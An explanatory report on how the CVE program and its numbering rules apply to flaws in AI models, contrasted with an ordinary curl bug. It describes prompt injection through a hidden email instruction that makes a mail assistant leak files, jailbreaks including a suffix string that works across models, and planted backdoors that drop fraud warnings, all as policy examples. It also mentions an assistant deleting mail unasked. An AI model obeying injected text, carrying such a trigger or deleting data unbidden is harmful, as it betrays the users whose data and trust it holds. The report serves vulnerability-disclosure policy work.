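# Whether CVE and Other Vulnerability Databases Accept Flaws in AI Models

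## What is a CVE ID, and what counts as a flaw in an AI model?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public system that gives each disclosed security flaw in a software or hardware product one shared identifier, the CVE ID. The ID consists of a prefix, a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-8926, and does not describe the flaw. Because everyone uses the same ID, the company that makes a product, the researcher who found the flaw and the administrator who has to patch it can be sure they mean the same flaw. Each published ID has a CVE Record, a short public entry that lists the affected product, the kind of flaw and at least one public reference.

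The CVE program is 27 years old. It had 327,000 Records in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). O'Flaherty's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organizations that may assign CVE IDs, had published more than 67,000 Records that year by mid-September, with 96,000 forecast by the end of the year. Much of this growth comes from people using AI to find bugs in ordinary software, which is different from finding flaws in AI. If a model finds a hole in a web browser, the CVE ID is for the browser. A hole in the AI product is a harder case, and a hole in the model itself is the hardest.

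### One bug, from report to patch

CVE developed around code that people write, ship and repair, so an ordinary bug best shows how it works. curl is a widely used open-source program that fetches data from web addresses. Users can store passwords for it in a file named .netrc, which can hold entries for several people on the same host. *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), curl's own advisory, explains that if a request gave a username but no password, and the file had no entry for that user, curl could use another user's password for that host.

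Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research found the bug, according to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. The report was submitted privately through HackerOne, a website for reporting security bugs. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes how curl's maintainers handle such reports. A team of seven reads each one, usually replies within the hour, and rejects most of them. The team moves reports of ordinary bugs that don't affect security to the public bug tracker. For the few reports that remain, the team and the reporter work out what triggers the flaw and what harm it can do, agree on a severity, and write a first patch. If the severity is low or medium, the patch goes into the public code immediately, with no mention of security, and is included in the next release. The team holds back fixes for more severe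 flaws until about 48 hours before the release.

Next, the team writes the advisory, which lists the affected versions, the exact code change that introduced the flaw and the change that removed it. The flaw also needs a CVE ID at this stage, which curl assigns itself because it is a CNA for its own products. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team then warns the makers of Linux distributions, at most seven days before the release, so that they can prepare their own packages.

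According to *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), Lutra Security's copy of the CVE Record for the password bug, curl reserved the ID on May 19, 2026, the advisory came out on June 24, and the Record came out on July 3. The Record came nine days after the advisory, but the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow a CNA 72 hours.

After that, others use the ID without curl's involvement. OSV republishes the Record as machine-readable data. A scanner compares the affected versions, 8.11.1 through 8.20.0, with the versions installed on a company's machines and raises an alert when they match. OSV's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026) also links to advisories from Red Hat, SUSE, Ubuntu and others who package curl for their own systems, all under the same number. Patch teams then decide what priority to give the flaw. For a different curl bug, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* lists two older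 Debian branches as vulnerable, with a note that the issue is minor, and two newer ones as fixed.

All of this works only if someone can tell which versions contain the faulty code, as they obviously can with curl.

### Who runs the system, and who decides

A Board sets the CVE Program's direction. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, is the secretariat, so it maintains the infrastructure and handles the administration. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US government agency, funds the program and is its sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine. CISA's contract with MITRE nearly expired in April 2025, which alarmed security teams (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

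The CNAs assign IDs and publish Records. There were more than 530 of them by August 2026. Many are suppliers that cover only their own products. Others are research groups, bug bounty companies or national incident response teams. Each works within a scope that the program has approved.

Roots oversee groups of CNAs and settle questions that the CNAs cannot. CISA and MITRE are the two Top-Level Roots and report directly to the Board. For example, an entry in GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, shows that curl belongs to the Red Hat Root. Red Hat's Root is under MITRE. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also under MITRE, according to a recent announcement from the CVE Program.

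For AI, the most important rule is the right of first refusal, which gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, the first chance to assign an ID. If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root must judge whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it directs another CNA to assign the ID, or a CNA of last resort if no other CNA will.

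MITRE also runs a CNA of last resort, which it says mostly handles products whose suppliers are not CNAs, along with cases where somebody has validly disputed a refusal. It says such disputes are common when a supplier has a "bug bar" and gives IDs only to flaws above a certain level of risk. After a successful dispute, the request joins the same queue as all the others. So where an AI developer is a CNA for its own products, it makes the first decision on whether a flaw in its model counts, and a researcher who disagrees faces a slow process.

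### Type, severity and added data

People often say "CVE" when they mean one of the labels that go with it. The password bug has all of them.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of error. curl filed its bug under CWE-522, "Insufficiently Protected Credentials". Bugs in other products can also be filed under CWE-522, but the CVE ID refers only to this bug.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a formula that turns a set of answers about an attack into a severity score from 0 to 10. For the curl bug, the answers were that an attack can come over the network, is easy, needs no account and no action by the victim, and seriously damages the secrecy and integrity of data but does not affect availability. Those answers produce a score of 9.1, or "Critical", in the OSV entry built from the CVE Record. curl's own team rated the same bug, under the same CVE ID,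 "Low". Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8926* cautions that scores for open-source components depend on vendor-specific factors, and a gap this wide is a good reason to be somewhat skeptical of any single severity score.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, takes in every CVE Record and has traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST can no longer keep up with submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) has added this data promptly only to Records that meet its priority criteria, and it has stopped routinely scoring flaws that a CNA has already scored. A flaw with a CVE ID will therefore still appear in the NVD, but NIST may not analyze it.

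### The layers of an AI product

curl is a program, and a flaw in it is a mistake in its code. An AI product is several things stacked together, only some of which are programs in that sense. Suppose that a company sells a mail assistant, which reads a customer's inbox, summarizes it and drafts replies.

The model's weights are at the bottom. They are the billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model gave roughly the outputs its developer wanted. They are stored in files, which anyone can download for some models. Nobody can trace most of what a large model does to particular weights, the way a programmer can point to the lines of curl that picked the wrong password. A model-level flaw is one whose cause lies in the weights. A clear example is a planted backdoor, which is hidden behavior that somebody put there and that a trigger sets off. The assistant might summarize mail faithfully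 for months, then leave out every warning about fraud once a message contains a certain odd phrase. Testing is unlikely to catch this, because the model behaves normally without the phrase.

The serving framework is the software that loads the weights into memory, runs text through them and returns the result. Its flaws are much like curl's. Some model file formats can hold program commands as well as numbers, and a framework that opens such a file without safeguards will run the commands. Someone who downloads a stranger's model and loads it this way may give the stranger control of their computer. The flaw is in the loading code, even if the numbers in the file are sound, and a patch to that code removes it.

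The application is the code that turns a general-purpose model into a mail assistant. It supplies the standing instructions, fetches the messages and carries out the actions the model requests, such as a search or a reply. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an AI application treats as instructions, and it does its damage at this layer. For example, an attacker sends the customer an email containing a hidden instruction, the model follows it, and the application sends out private mail. The attack works for two reasons. The model did not separate the instruction from the material it was summarizing, which is a problem in the weights. The application also gave a model that reads strangers' mail a way to send data out. The company can close that route with ordinary code. Further training may make the model's mistake rarer, but the company has no comparable repair for it.

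Most customers use a model through a hosted service, a product that runs only on its supplier's servers. The service includes accounts, content filters and whichever version of the model the supplier is currently running. CVE can already cover such products, and it has a tag for Records that cover only hosted services. Customers can use the service to enter a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The supplier can respond fastest by adding a filter to the service, and customers have nothing to patch. But the filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the jailbreak should still work if another company runs the same model without the filter.

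### Other kinds of AI flaw

Researchers use several more terms that overlap with these. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign might make an image recognition system report a speed limit. This is similar to a jailbreak because the attacker changes only the input, not the model.

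Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker adds material to the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Strictly speaking, this is a method of attack, not a flaw in the finished product. It can result in a backdoor or a loss of accuracy. An attacker with direct access to the weights may also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data.

"Behavioral flaw" is the broadest term. It covers any unwanted pattern in what a model says or does, whether or not an attacker provokes it. A mail assistant has a behavioral flaw if it praises its owner's worst drafts, or if it occasionally deletes messages nobody asked it to delete. A security team would probably ignore the praise, but the deletions are harder to dismiss because the owner has lost data, which is the kind of harm security teams exist to prevent. Yet no attacker was involved, and there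 may be no mistake in the code.

### Product or model?

The curl Record could list a product, a range of affected versions and a fixed version to upgrade to. Unsafe loading of a model file fits that pattern, and so does at least the part of the mail leak that lies in the application. A backdoored model is somewhat like a tampered program, because one particular file has the hidden behavior and a clean copy does not. But once other people have retrained that file and put it into their own products under new names, it is unclear whose product is affected and who should assign the ID.

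Jailbreaks are the hardest of these flaws to fit into CVE, because training a model to resist one wording tends to leave other wordings that work. A supplier can make each version harder to break than the last and still have none that it could honestly list as unaffected. Adversarial examples raise much the same problem. One could argue that a jailbreak is a vulnerability whatever its cause, because an attacker got past a limit the developer set. One could also argue that imperfect refusal is simply how these models behave, in which case a separate CVE ID for every successful wording would record very little that anyone could act on. CVE identifies vulnerabilities in products, so somebody has to decide whether each of these flaws is a vulnerability in a product or a property of the model.

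## What do the CVE rules say about flaws in AI models?

CNAs make that decision under the CNA Operational Rules. The CVE Program approved the current version, 4.2.0, on August 20, 2026, and it took effect five days later. The document mentions artificial intelligence once, in rule 4.2.3, and never mentions jailbreaks, prompts, training data or model weights. So whether a flaw in a model can get a CVE ID depends mostly on general rules, whose examples come from ordinary software and hardware.

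A CNA has to follow rules that use MUST or MUST NOT. Rules that use SHOULD or SHOULD NOT are recommendations, and rules that use MAY leave the choice to the CNA. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, so two CNAs can reach opposite conclusions about the same jailbreak without either breaking a rule.

### The definition and its two halves

Section 4.1 opens with a two-part definition of a vulnerability. The first part describes an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. In practice, an attacker reads or changes data without permission, or stops the product from working. The second part describes a set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

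Only a semicolon separates the two halves of the definition, so it isn't clear whether a flaw has to meet both. Rule 4.1.2 suggests that one is enough. It recommends that CNAs not count anything without a security impact as a vulnerability, and its examples of an impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, and "another violation of security policy". A CNA could still read the halves as two descriptions of the same thing and require both.

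This matters for jailbreaks, which are hard to fit into the first half of the definition. Suppose a user talks a hosted chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. The user has not seen or changed anyone else's data, and the service is still running for everybody else. The integrity of the model's output has arguably suffered, although the user got exactly the output they wanted.

The second half applies if the developer's limit on dangerous answers is a security policy, a term the rules do not define. The developer could call it a content policy unrelated to security. A researcher could reply that the developer built the limit to withstand hostile users and tests it against attacks, which would make it at least an implicit security policy. Either side could be right, because Rule 4.4 lists violations of a security policy "or claim" among the matters CNAs must use their judgment to decide.

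The term "product" is easier to apply to AI models. The glossary to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025) uses it for services, components, packages and specifications as well as whole programs. A hosted chatbot is a service, and a downloadable set of weights is at least a component or a package. The definition doesn't require the cause of the flaw to be in code.

Behavioral flaws that involve no attacker fit the definition less well. A mail assistant that occasionally deletes messages unasked harms integrity and availability, but the first half of the definition also requires that someone can exploit the weakness. If no attacker can cause the deletions, a CNA would have to rely on the second half and treat the owner's expectation that the assistant won't delete mail unasked as an implicit security policy. An assistant that praises bad drafts has no security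 impact, so rule 4.1.2 counts against calling that behavior a vulnerability.

Under rule 4.1.1, if a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs SHOULD agree. There is no matching rule for when a supplier determines that its product has none. An AI developer can therefore record a jailbreak as a vulnerability with little risk of contradiction, but a refusal to do so is open to challenge.

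### Imperfect defenses and tampered products

Rule 4.1.6 is probably the best argument for an AI developer that wants to reject a jailbreak report. It recommends that CNAs not count the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. Exploit mitigations make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. Antivirus software is an example of imperfect detection. A well-disguised virus can get past the scanner, but people expect scanners to miss some viruses, and one miss doesn't mean that the scanner has a bug.

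A content filter in front of a chatbot is clearly a detection technique of this kind. Refusal training is harder to classify. It resembles detection because it teaches the model to recognize and decline dangerous requests, but it also shapes how the product itself behaves and isn't a separate safeguard in front of it.

Rule 4.1.6 gives two examples of exceptions. One is a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented the defense. A filter that skipped every message over a certain length, for instance, would be an ordinary bug. The other is a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". For jailbreaks, this oddly means that the weaker a model's refusals are, the better the case for a CVE ID. A researcher who can defeat the refusals almost every time with one trick could call them fundamentally ineffective, while a supplier whose model resists most attempts could call its refusals merely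 imperfect. The rules set no threshold for deciding which description applies.

This wording is new in version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules. In the previous version, 4.1.0, the equivalent rule covered only "detection bypass attacks", and its example of an exception was a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. Researchers could cite that example if a developer advertised that its model blocked a certain kind of request and the model failed to block it. Version 4.2.0 extends the rule to exploit mitigations and drops the example. A broken claim might still count as an exception, since the exceptions listed are only examples, but the rule no longer mentions that case. Removing the example is probably the change in 4.2.0 that matters most for jailbreaks, although nothing in the revision history suggests that the program had AI in mind.

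Two other rules affect whether a planted backdoor counts as a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.7, CNAs MUST NOT count general-purpose malicious code, such as a virus, which is harmful but isn't a flaw in a product. Under rule 4.1.8, a CNA MAY, but doesn't have to, count a product that somebody has modified to make it malicious, for example with trojan horses, backdoors or "similar supply chain compromises". In ordinary software, a backdoor is a hidden way into a program, but the rule seems to fit tampered model weights just as well.

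Researchers also make backdoored models so that others can practice finding the triggers. These backdoors should not get CVE IDs, because rule 4.2.18 forbids assigning IDs to vulnerabilities deliberately built in for education or research.

### One flaw or several?

Once a CNA has found a vulnerability, it has to decide how many IDs to assign. The main test is whether the flaws are independently fixable, meaning the supplier can fix one without fixing the other. If so, rules 4.1.9 and 4.2.11 support separate IDs. If the CNA is unsure, rule 4.2.12 recommends a single ID.

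The CVE Program's glossary defines a "fix" as any change to software that remediates, mitigates or otherwise addresses a vulnerability, so a new filter would count. Rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning an ID whether or not a fix is available, so the lack of a complete cure for jailbreaks is not in itself a reason to refuse an ID.

However, the result of the test depends on the remedy. Suppose one jailbreak uses role play and another puts the request in a rare language. The supplier could filter out rare languages and leave role play alone, so the two look independently fixable and should have separate IDs. If the supplier retrains the model instead, nobody can be sure in advance whether training against one trick will also stop the other. Because the CNA would be unsure, it should assign a single ID. This default should at least keep each new wording of the same trick from getting its own ID.

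When the same flaw appears in several products, rule 4.2.13 applies. A CNA MUST NOT assign more than one ID if the products are vulnerable because they share the faulty code. If they don't share it, or the CNA can't tell whether they do, the CNA SHOULD assign separate IDs. The rules do not address whether weights are code. Treating weights as code seems sensible for copies of one model, because the copies start as the same file, but each round of retraining changes the weights and might remove the flaw.

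Rule 4.2.14 covers a product that is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another product. Suppose five programs use the same protocol for sending files. If the protocol has a secure mode that all five failed to use, each program MUST get its own ID. If there is no secure way to use the protocol, the flaw MUST have a single ID. This rule is very important for prompt injection because most AI applications are built on somebody else's model.

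### When the AI wording entered

Version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) did not mention AI. It did not strictly define a vulnerability and mostly left each CNA to decide what counted as one. Its appendix described a vulnerability in general terms as a weakness in "the computational logic (e.g., code)" of software and hardware, usually fixed by a coding change, but CNAs did not have to use this description. Suppliers had more power to declare a vulnerability than they have now. If a product's owner considered something a vulnerability, everyone else had to accept that.

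The rules on hosted services were the bigger obstacle for chatbots. Under rules 7.4.4 to 7.4.6, a CNA could assign an ID for a product its customers did not control only if the CNA owned the product and the flaw required customers or peers to act. Customers can do nothing about a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, so in effect such a jailbreak could not get an ID.

Version 4.0 of the CVE rules introduced the wording on AI. Under rule 4.2.3, CNAs MUST NOT treat the type of technology, such as cloud, on-premises, artificial intelligence or machine learning, as "the sole basis for determining assignment". The CVE Program approved version 4.0 on May 8, 2024, after a rewrite that began in mid-2022. CNAs had 90 days to adjust, and the CVE Program (2024) announced on August 8 that the new rules had taken effect.

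The secretariat's notice to CNAs listed this among the most significant changes. The CVE Program summarized it as "nothing is automatically out of bounds", including AI. *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, a We Speak CVE podcast episode with three CVE Board members, also presented assignment as technology neutral. The wording of Rule 4.2.3 stayed the same in version 4.1.0, from May 2025, and in version 4.2.0.

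Under this rule, a CNA cannot refuse to assign a CVE ID solely because a flaw involves AI, but it can still argue that the flaw is not a vulnerability, for example because everyone knows that refusals are imperfect. The rule is in section 4.2, which CNAs apply after they have determined under section 4.1 that a vulnerability exists. Read strictly, it does not govern that first determination, where most disagreements over jailbreaks arise. The secretariat's shorthand suggests a broader intention, but a CNA that rejects a jailbreak for a reason other than its involving AI is probably within the rules.

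Version 4.0 made two other changes that may have mattered more for AI flaws than the sentence about AI. It adopted the current definition, which does not mention code, and it replaced the restrictions on hosted services with rule 5.1.11.1. This rule requires CNAs to add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to Records that cover only hosted services. If the flaw also affects a version that customers run themselves, the CNA must leave the tag off.

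### Four cases

The table applies version 4.2.0 of the CVE rules to four kinds of AI flaw. The results are inferences from the rules' wording, not rulings by the CVE Program.

| Case | What the text decides | What it leaves to judgment | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted chatbot | A service is a product. AI cannot be the only reason to refuse (4.2.3). A Record would need the hosted-service tag (5.1.11.1). | Is the developer's limit a security policy (4.1, 4.1.2)? Is refusal training an inherently imperfect defense (4.1.6)? | No ID unless the supplier wants one or a Root disagrees with it |
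| One attack on several unrelated open-weight models | Retraining one model does not fix the others. Products that share no code should get separate IDs (4.2.13). | The same two questions, and whether a common design counts as shared functionality (4.2.14) | If it is a vulnerability at all, one ID per model |
| Downloadable weights with a planted backdoor | A CNA may assign an ID (4.1.8), except for research samples (4.2.18). | Whether to use that permission, and whether retrained copies share "code" (4.2.13) | An ID is possible, and likelier if the trigger causes clear harm |
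| Prompt injection that makes an assistant leak files | The leak harms confidentiality (4.1). Causes that depend on each other make one vulnerability (4.1.10). | Whether the harm is significant, if the flaw is not public (4.2.2) | An ID for the assistant |

The user who got the recipe for a poison did so by jailbreaking a hosted chatbot. The chatbot's supplier is the first to decide whether this is a vulnerability, and it can argue that the limit the user bypassed is not a security policy, that rule 4.1.6 excludes the bypass, or both. If it cannot decide after a reasonable effort, rule 4.4.3 recommends that it err on the side of assigning an ID, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This recommendation applies only in cases of real doubt, so a supplier that is sure of its answer can ignore it.

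If the same jailbreak makes the chatbot reveal another customer's conversation, it harms confidentiality, so the supplier can no longer dismiss it as a matter of content, and an ID would be hard to refuse. Writing the CVE Record would not be much of a problem, because rule 5.1.3 lets a CNA identify the affected product by dates as well as by versions, which suits a service whose supplier changes the model without announcing it.

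**One attack on several unrelated models.** Suppose a researcher finds a string of odd characters that, pasted after a dangerous request, gets five models to comply. Five developers trained the models separately, and anyone can download the weights. A person who jailbreaks a model on their own computer has gone against the developer's wishes, but it is not clear that they have violated anyone's security policy. Their action is somewhat similar to the well-known changes an authorized user makes to a product's settings or to the product while it is running, which Rule 4.1.3.5 recommends that CNAs not count as vulnerabilities. The researcher has a stronger case if a company offers one of the models to the public and its customers use the string to get past the company's limits.

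If the attack reveals a vulnerability, rule 4.2.13 points to five IDs, because the five models share no weights and retraining one does not change the others. To get a single ID, the researcher would have to argue under rule 4.2.14 that all five models depend on a common design that nobody can use securely. The glossary counts specifications as products, but a general way of training models is not much like a published specification. If the CNA is unsure whether the design can be used securely, rule 4.2.14 recommends separate IDs.

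So defenders might have to connect five Records to learn that the same string works on all five models. Any of the five developers that is a CNA gets the first chance to assign an ID for its own model, but the CVE Program told companies in 2024 that it would not contact a supplier that is not a CNA to offer it the same chance.

Suppose someone plants a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, so that a trigger makes it leave fraud warnings out of its summaries, and uploads the result under a similar name. This is close to what rule 4.1.8 describes, and the missing warnings are a loss of integrity. If the trigger only made the model tell a joke, there would be no security impact, and rule 4.1.2 would weigh against assigning a CVE ID.

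Which rule applies may depend on how the backdoor got into the model. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the developer's own release contains the backdoor, and nobody modified a finished product. The phrase "similar supply chain compromises" seems broad enough to cover that case. If somebody trained the model to be malicious from the beginning, rule 4.1.7 might apply instead. It bars counting general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so it would apply only if weights count as code.

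A Record could list the tampered file as affected and the original as unaffected. Finding someone to assign the ID could be harder, because an attacker who uploads a tampered model is unlikely to be a CNA. The request would probably go to a CNA of last resort. Rule 4.2.16.6 requires a CNA that has built a product on a model with a backdoor to notify the model's supplier and, if the supplier is also a CNA, to let the supplier decide first.

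**A prompt injection that leaks files** is the clearest of the four cases. If a hidden instruction in an email makes the mail assistant send private files to an attacker, the harm to confidentiality meets the first half of the definition without any argument about policy. Rule 4.1.6 covers only the ability to get past an imperfect injection filter, so it doesn't cover the leak the researcher is reporting, even if the supplier points out that the attacker had to get past such a filter first.

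The model's mistake and the application's open route cause the leak only in combination, so rule 4.1.10 recommends treating them as one vulnerability. Rule 4.2.14 helps decide which product that vulnerability belongs to. The company can close the route by which the files left, so there is a secure way to use the model. Each assistant that leaves such a route open therefore MUST have its own ID, and the model gets none. If a CNA concluded that no application can securely let this model read strangers' mail, the same rule would require a single ID for the flaw, and the model would be the natural product to name.

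The flaw may still not get an ID if the assistant is a hosted service and the supplier fixes the leak before it becomes public. Rule 4.2.2 recommends an ID for a vulnerability that is public or soon will be. Otherwise, it recommends disclosure and an ID only if the flaw could cause significant harm or if others need to act or assess their risk. The secretariat's 2024 notice leaves the meaning of "significant harm" to the CNA. A supplier could therefore fix a minor leak without disclosing it and stay within the rules.

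### If the supplier declines

If a supplier refuses to assign an ID for a public flaw, the Root must make its own judgment about the flaw. This applies even if the supplier has announced in advance that it will not assign IDs for a whole class of flaws, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks. Such a policy lets the supplier avoid assigning the ID itself, but under rule 4.2.1.2 it does not determine whether a vulnerability exists.

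Rule 4.2.1.3 distinguishes two kinds of refusal for flaws that are not yet public. If the supplier agrees that there is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an ID, the person asking can go to a CNA of last resort or, if they are a CNA with a suitable scope, assign the ID themselves. If the supplier finds no vulnerability, as will usually happen with a jailbreak, the person asking has to open a dispute. Version 4.1.0 sent both kinds of refusal to dispute resolution, so the 2026 rules have made the first kind easier to get around.

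Under the dispute policy in the CVE Program's 2025 documents, a person who disagrees with a CNA's decision first sends that CNA their reasons in writing. The CNA has three business days to acknowledge them and then five more to decide, although it can ask for extra time. If the extension goes beyond 15 business days, the dispute may go to the Root. A party who loses can appeal to the Root and then to the Top-Level Root. The Council of Roots, which consists of the Top-Level Roots, may then choose to hear the case, and its decision is final.

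Much of this policy concerns corrections to existing Records, so it is somewhat awkward to apply to requests for new ones. But when people agree that a bug exists and disagree about whether it is a vulnerability, a CNA of last resort may publish a new Record tagged "disputed" from the start. A jailbreak could get an ID this way even if the model's supplier continued to deny that it was a vulnerability.

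An issue sometimes gets a CVE Record even after a CNA has refused it. The minutes of the CVE Board (2026) for January 7 describe a case in which a supplier, itself a CNA, did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. Another CNA took the matter to MITRE's Top-Level Root on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the Record itself. The minutes do not name the companies or describe the flaw, so the case shows how the procedure can work but not how it applies to AI.

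Under rule 4.2.1.2, once a Root finds a vulnerability, it must get another CNA to assign the ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. But according to the same minutes, the Board heard that the 72-hour period for assignment begins only after somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists. A dispute over a jailbreak is usually about whether there is a vulnerability at all, so on the Board's reading, the period might not start until the dispute is essentially over.

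Alec Summers of MITRE told CyberScoop that the dispute and escalation policies exist for cases where a CNA denies that an outside researcher has found a vulnerability. They should work well when the parties disagree about facts, such as whether an attack exposes data. They may help less with jailbreaks, because both sides can agree on what the model did and still disagree about whether it violated a security policy. The Root would have to decide that question, also without a definition of "security policy."

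Even if the Root decides in the researcher's favor, the request may have to wait at MITRE's CNA of last resort. MITRE gives priority to vulnerabilities that it can identify with few resources and whose inclusion best serves the public, and it mentions "raising awareness of emerging threats" as a possible benefit. A new kind of attack on models might get priority for that reason, but another variation on a familiar attack probably would not.

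Version 4.2.0 also added a condition under which a supplier loses its right of first refusal. Rule 3.2.4.2 requires a CNA to offer some way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning it and publishing the Record. If an AI developer accepted requests only through a bounty program that bound researchers to secrecy, it would lose that right, and a researcher could go directly to another CNA.

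### How a jailbreak could come to count

A flaw can come to count as a vulnerability even if the product hasn't changed. Under Rule 4.1.13, CNAs MAY recognize new vulnerabilities, or new types of them, because of "sociotechnical and other changes over time". Examples include a cryptographic algorithm that became insecure as computers got faster, and the use of unencrypted protocols, which people used to accept more readily. A CNA could apply the same reasoning to a jailbreak that did little harm when the model could only write text but became dangerous once companies connected the model to mail and files.

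Roots could also act without a change to the main rules. The introduction to section 4.1 allows them to give their CNAs extra guidance on what counts as a vulnerability. Rule 2.2.1 also lets them add rules for those CNAs, if their Top-Level Root approves and the additions do not conflict with the main rules. A Root with several AI developers under it could, for example, explain when a limit on a model's answers is a security policy.

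Under rule 4.4.4, if a consensus develops around a "Vulnerability-like" issue, the program MUST consider whether and how to update its rules and guidance. It does not have to reach any particular decision, and so far its AI working group has only attempted guidance. Any new rule would apply only to future decisions, because rule 2.1.5 forbids the program from applying changes retroactively to existing IDs and Records.

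## What has the CVE Program decided about AI flaws since 2024?

The CVE Program's only binding decision about AI flaws since 2024 is that a CNA cannot refuse to assign an ID solely because a flaw involves AI. The program has not decided which flaws in a model count as vulnerabilities. An AI working group took up that question in 2024 and had a draft playbook for the Board by October 2025, but the program does not appear to have published it. In 2026 the program paid more attention to the growing number of bugs that AI finds in ordinary software.

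Most of this history comes from the Board's minutes, which are brief and rarely name the speaker in a discussion. Since December 2024, many have ended with a note that Microsoft's Copilot wrote the first draft and the CVE Program then edited it. Phrases in the minutes may therefore not be anyone's actual words.

### The first workshop

In spring 2024 the Board met in Raleigh, North Carolina, after VulnCon, a vulnerability management conference, and spent part of the day on an AI workshop. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for April 17, participants sorted examples of AI "vulnerabilities" into categories and discussed whether each deserved a CVE ID. They applied a draft of the CNA rules, version 4.0, which the Board had not yet voted on, and found it helpful. They concluded that there was "no reason that we cannot assign CVE IDs" to vulnerabilities in large language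 models.

That is the clearest statement in the Board's records in favor of IDs for model flaws, but it was the conclusion of a workshop, not a vote. It also concerns "vulnerabilities" in language models without establishing whether a jailbreak, for example, is one. The notes do not include the examples or how the participants classified them.

After the workshop, the chair of a working group for CNAs offered to draft a blog post on which AI flaws the program considered in scope. By July 10, the program had published the post as the first in a planned series explaining CVE's position and where to take problems that CVE does not cover. The post evidently did not settle the matter, because the program's notes from its July 10 meeting describe the AI working group as still determining the program's "swim lanes" for AI.

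The group grew out of a couple of extra meetings after the workshop. By August 2024 it was meeting every second Monday and collecting use cases from which it hoped to derive principles. Early on, members reported difficulty with the many AI issues that are about data, and they wanted to understand those better before settling on any principles. The CVE Program's notes for August 7 do not explain the difficulty further. It probably arises because a CVE ID is for a flaw in a product, while a model's bad behavior may come from its training data.

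### The four questions of August 2024

On August 21, 2024, the group told the Board that it was not ready to publish a second post and needed the Board's help. CNAs of last resort kept getting the same kinds of questions about AI, and the group wanted to use those cases to write a policy on "guardrails", meaning limits on what should get an ID. The CVE Program's notes list four topics the group was considering.

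The first was AI tools. The group considered a vulnerability in a particular AI product straightforward, because CVE already handles vulnerabilities in tools.

Second, the group asked whether poor output from an AI product could be a vulnerability and whether it deserved a CVE entry. Under the current rules the answer is usually no, since a vulnerability should have a security impact. A coding assistant that regularly writes insecure code is a harder case. The vulnerabilities in the programs it writes can get their own IDs, but it is less clear whether the assistant itself has a vulnerability.

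The third topic was the use of a product outside the field it was trained for. The group's example was a company that applies an AI product trained on medical conditions to business situations and gets poor results. This doesn't seem to be a vulnerability in the product, since nobody has attacked it and the mistake is the company's.

The fourth topic was how to record which versions of an AI service are affected when its supplier updates it daily or more often and attackers may be using a public exploit against it. The Board discussed treating this like the similar problem with cloud services. That approach seems right, and a CNA can now identify an affected service by date.

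None of the four topics is about jailbreaks or planted backdoors. Jailbreaks don't fit well under output quality, because a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for making a poison may be accurate, and the problem is that the user got past a limit. So in August 2024 the group was asking mostly about AI products that work badly or change quickly, and less about products that somebody has attacked.

At the same meeting, a Board member asked whether the Board was supposed to review a charter and then vote on new working groups. It was, but it had done neither for this one, so a member of the group agreed to draft a charter.

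### A warning and a survey

The program presented its new rules to CNAs at an online workshop on October 29, 2024. Board member Art Manion described an "open approach to cloud and AI" and emphasized the CNAs' own judgment, according to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024). The program's longer *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) add that a CNA still has discretion over what it assigns IDs for. CNAs were therefore allowed to assign IDs to AI flaws, but they had no guidance on which ones.

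On December 11 a Board member urged the program to define its guardrails soon. The member warned that without clear guidelines, external organizations might shape the scope of CVE for AI, and the results could be inconsistent. The concern was reasonable because requests were already arriving, and every CNA that answered one was in effect setting its own policy. The Secretariat was told to ask the chair about reporting the group's findings by the first Board meeting in January.

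At that December meeting, the Board also discussed cloud vulnerabilities that require no action from users. Google had just announced that it would assign CVE IDs to such flaws, following a similar move by Microsoft in June 2024. This practice weakens the argument that flaws in hosted AI products need no ID if customers have nothing to patch. Some people at the meeting worried that CNAs would misunderstand what the practice required of them.

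The AI working group, which now had 30 members, had meanwhile written a survey to ask the broader community what was "CVE-able" in AI, according to the CVE Program's December notes. By January 22, 2025, the group had results, which were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025).

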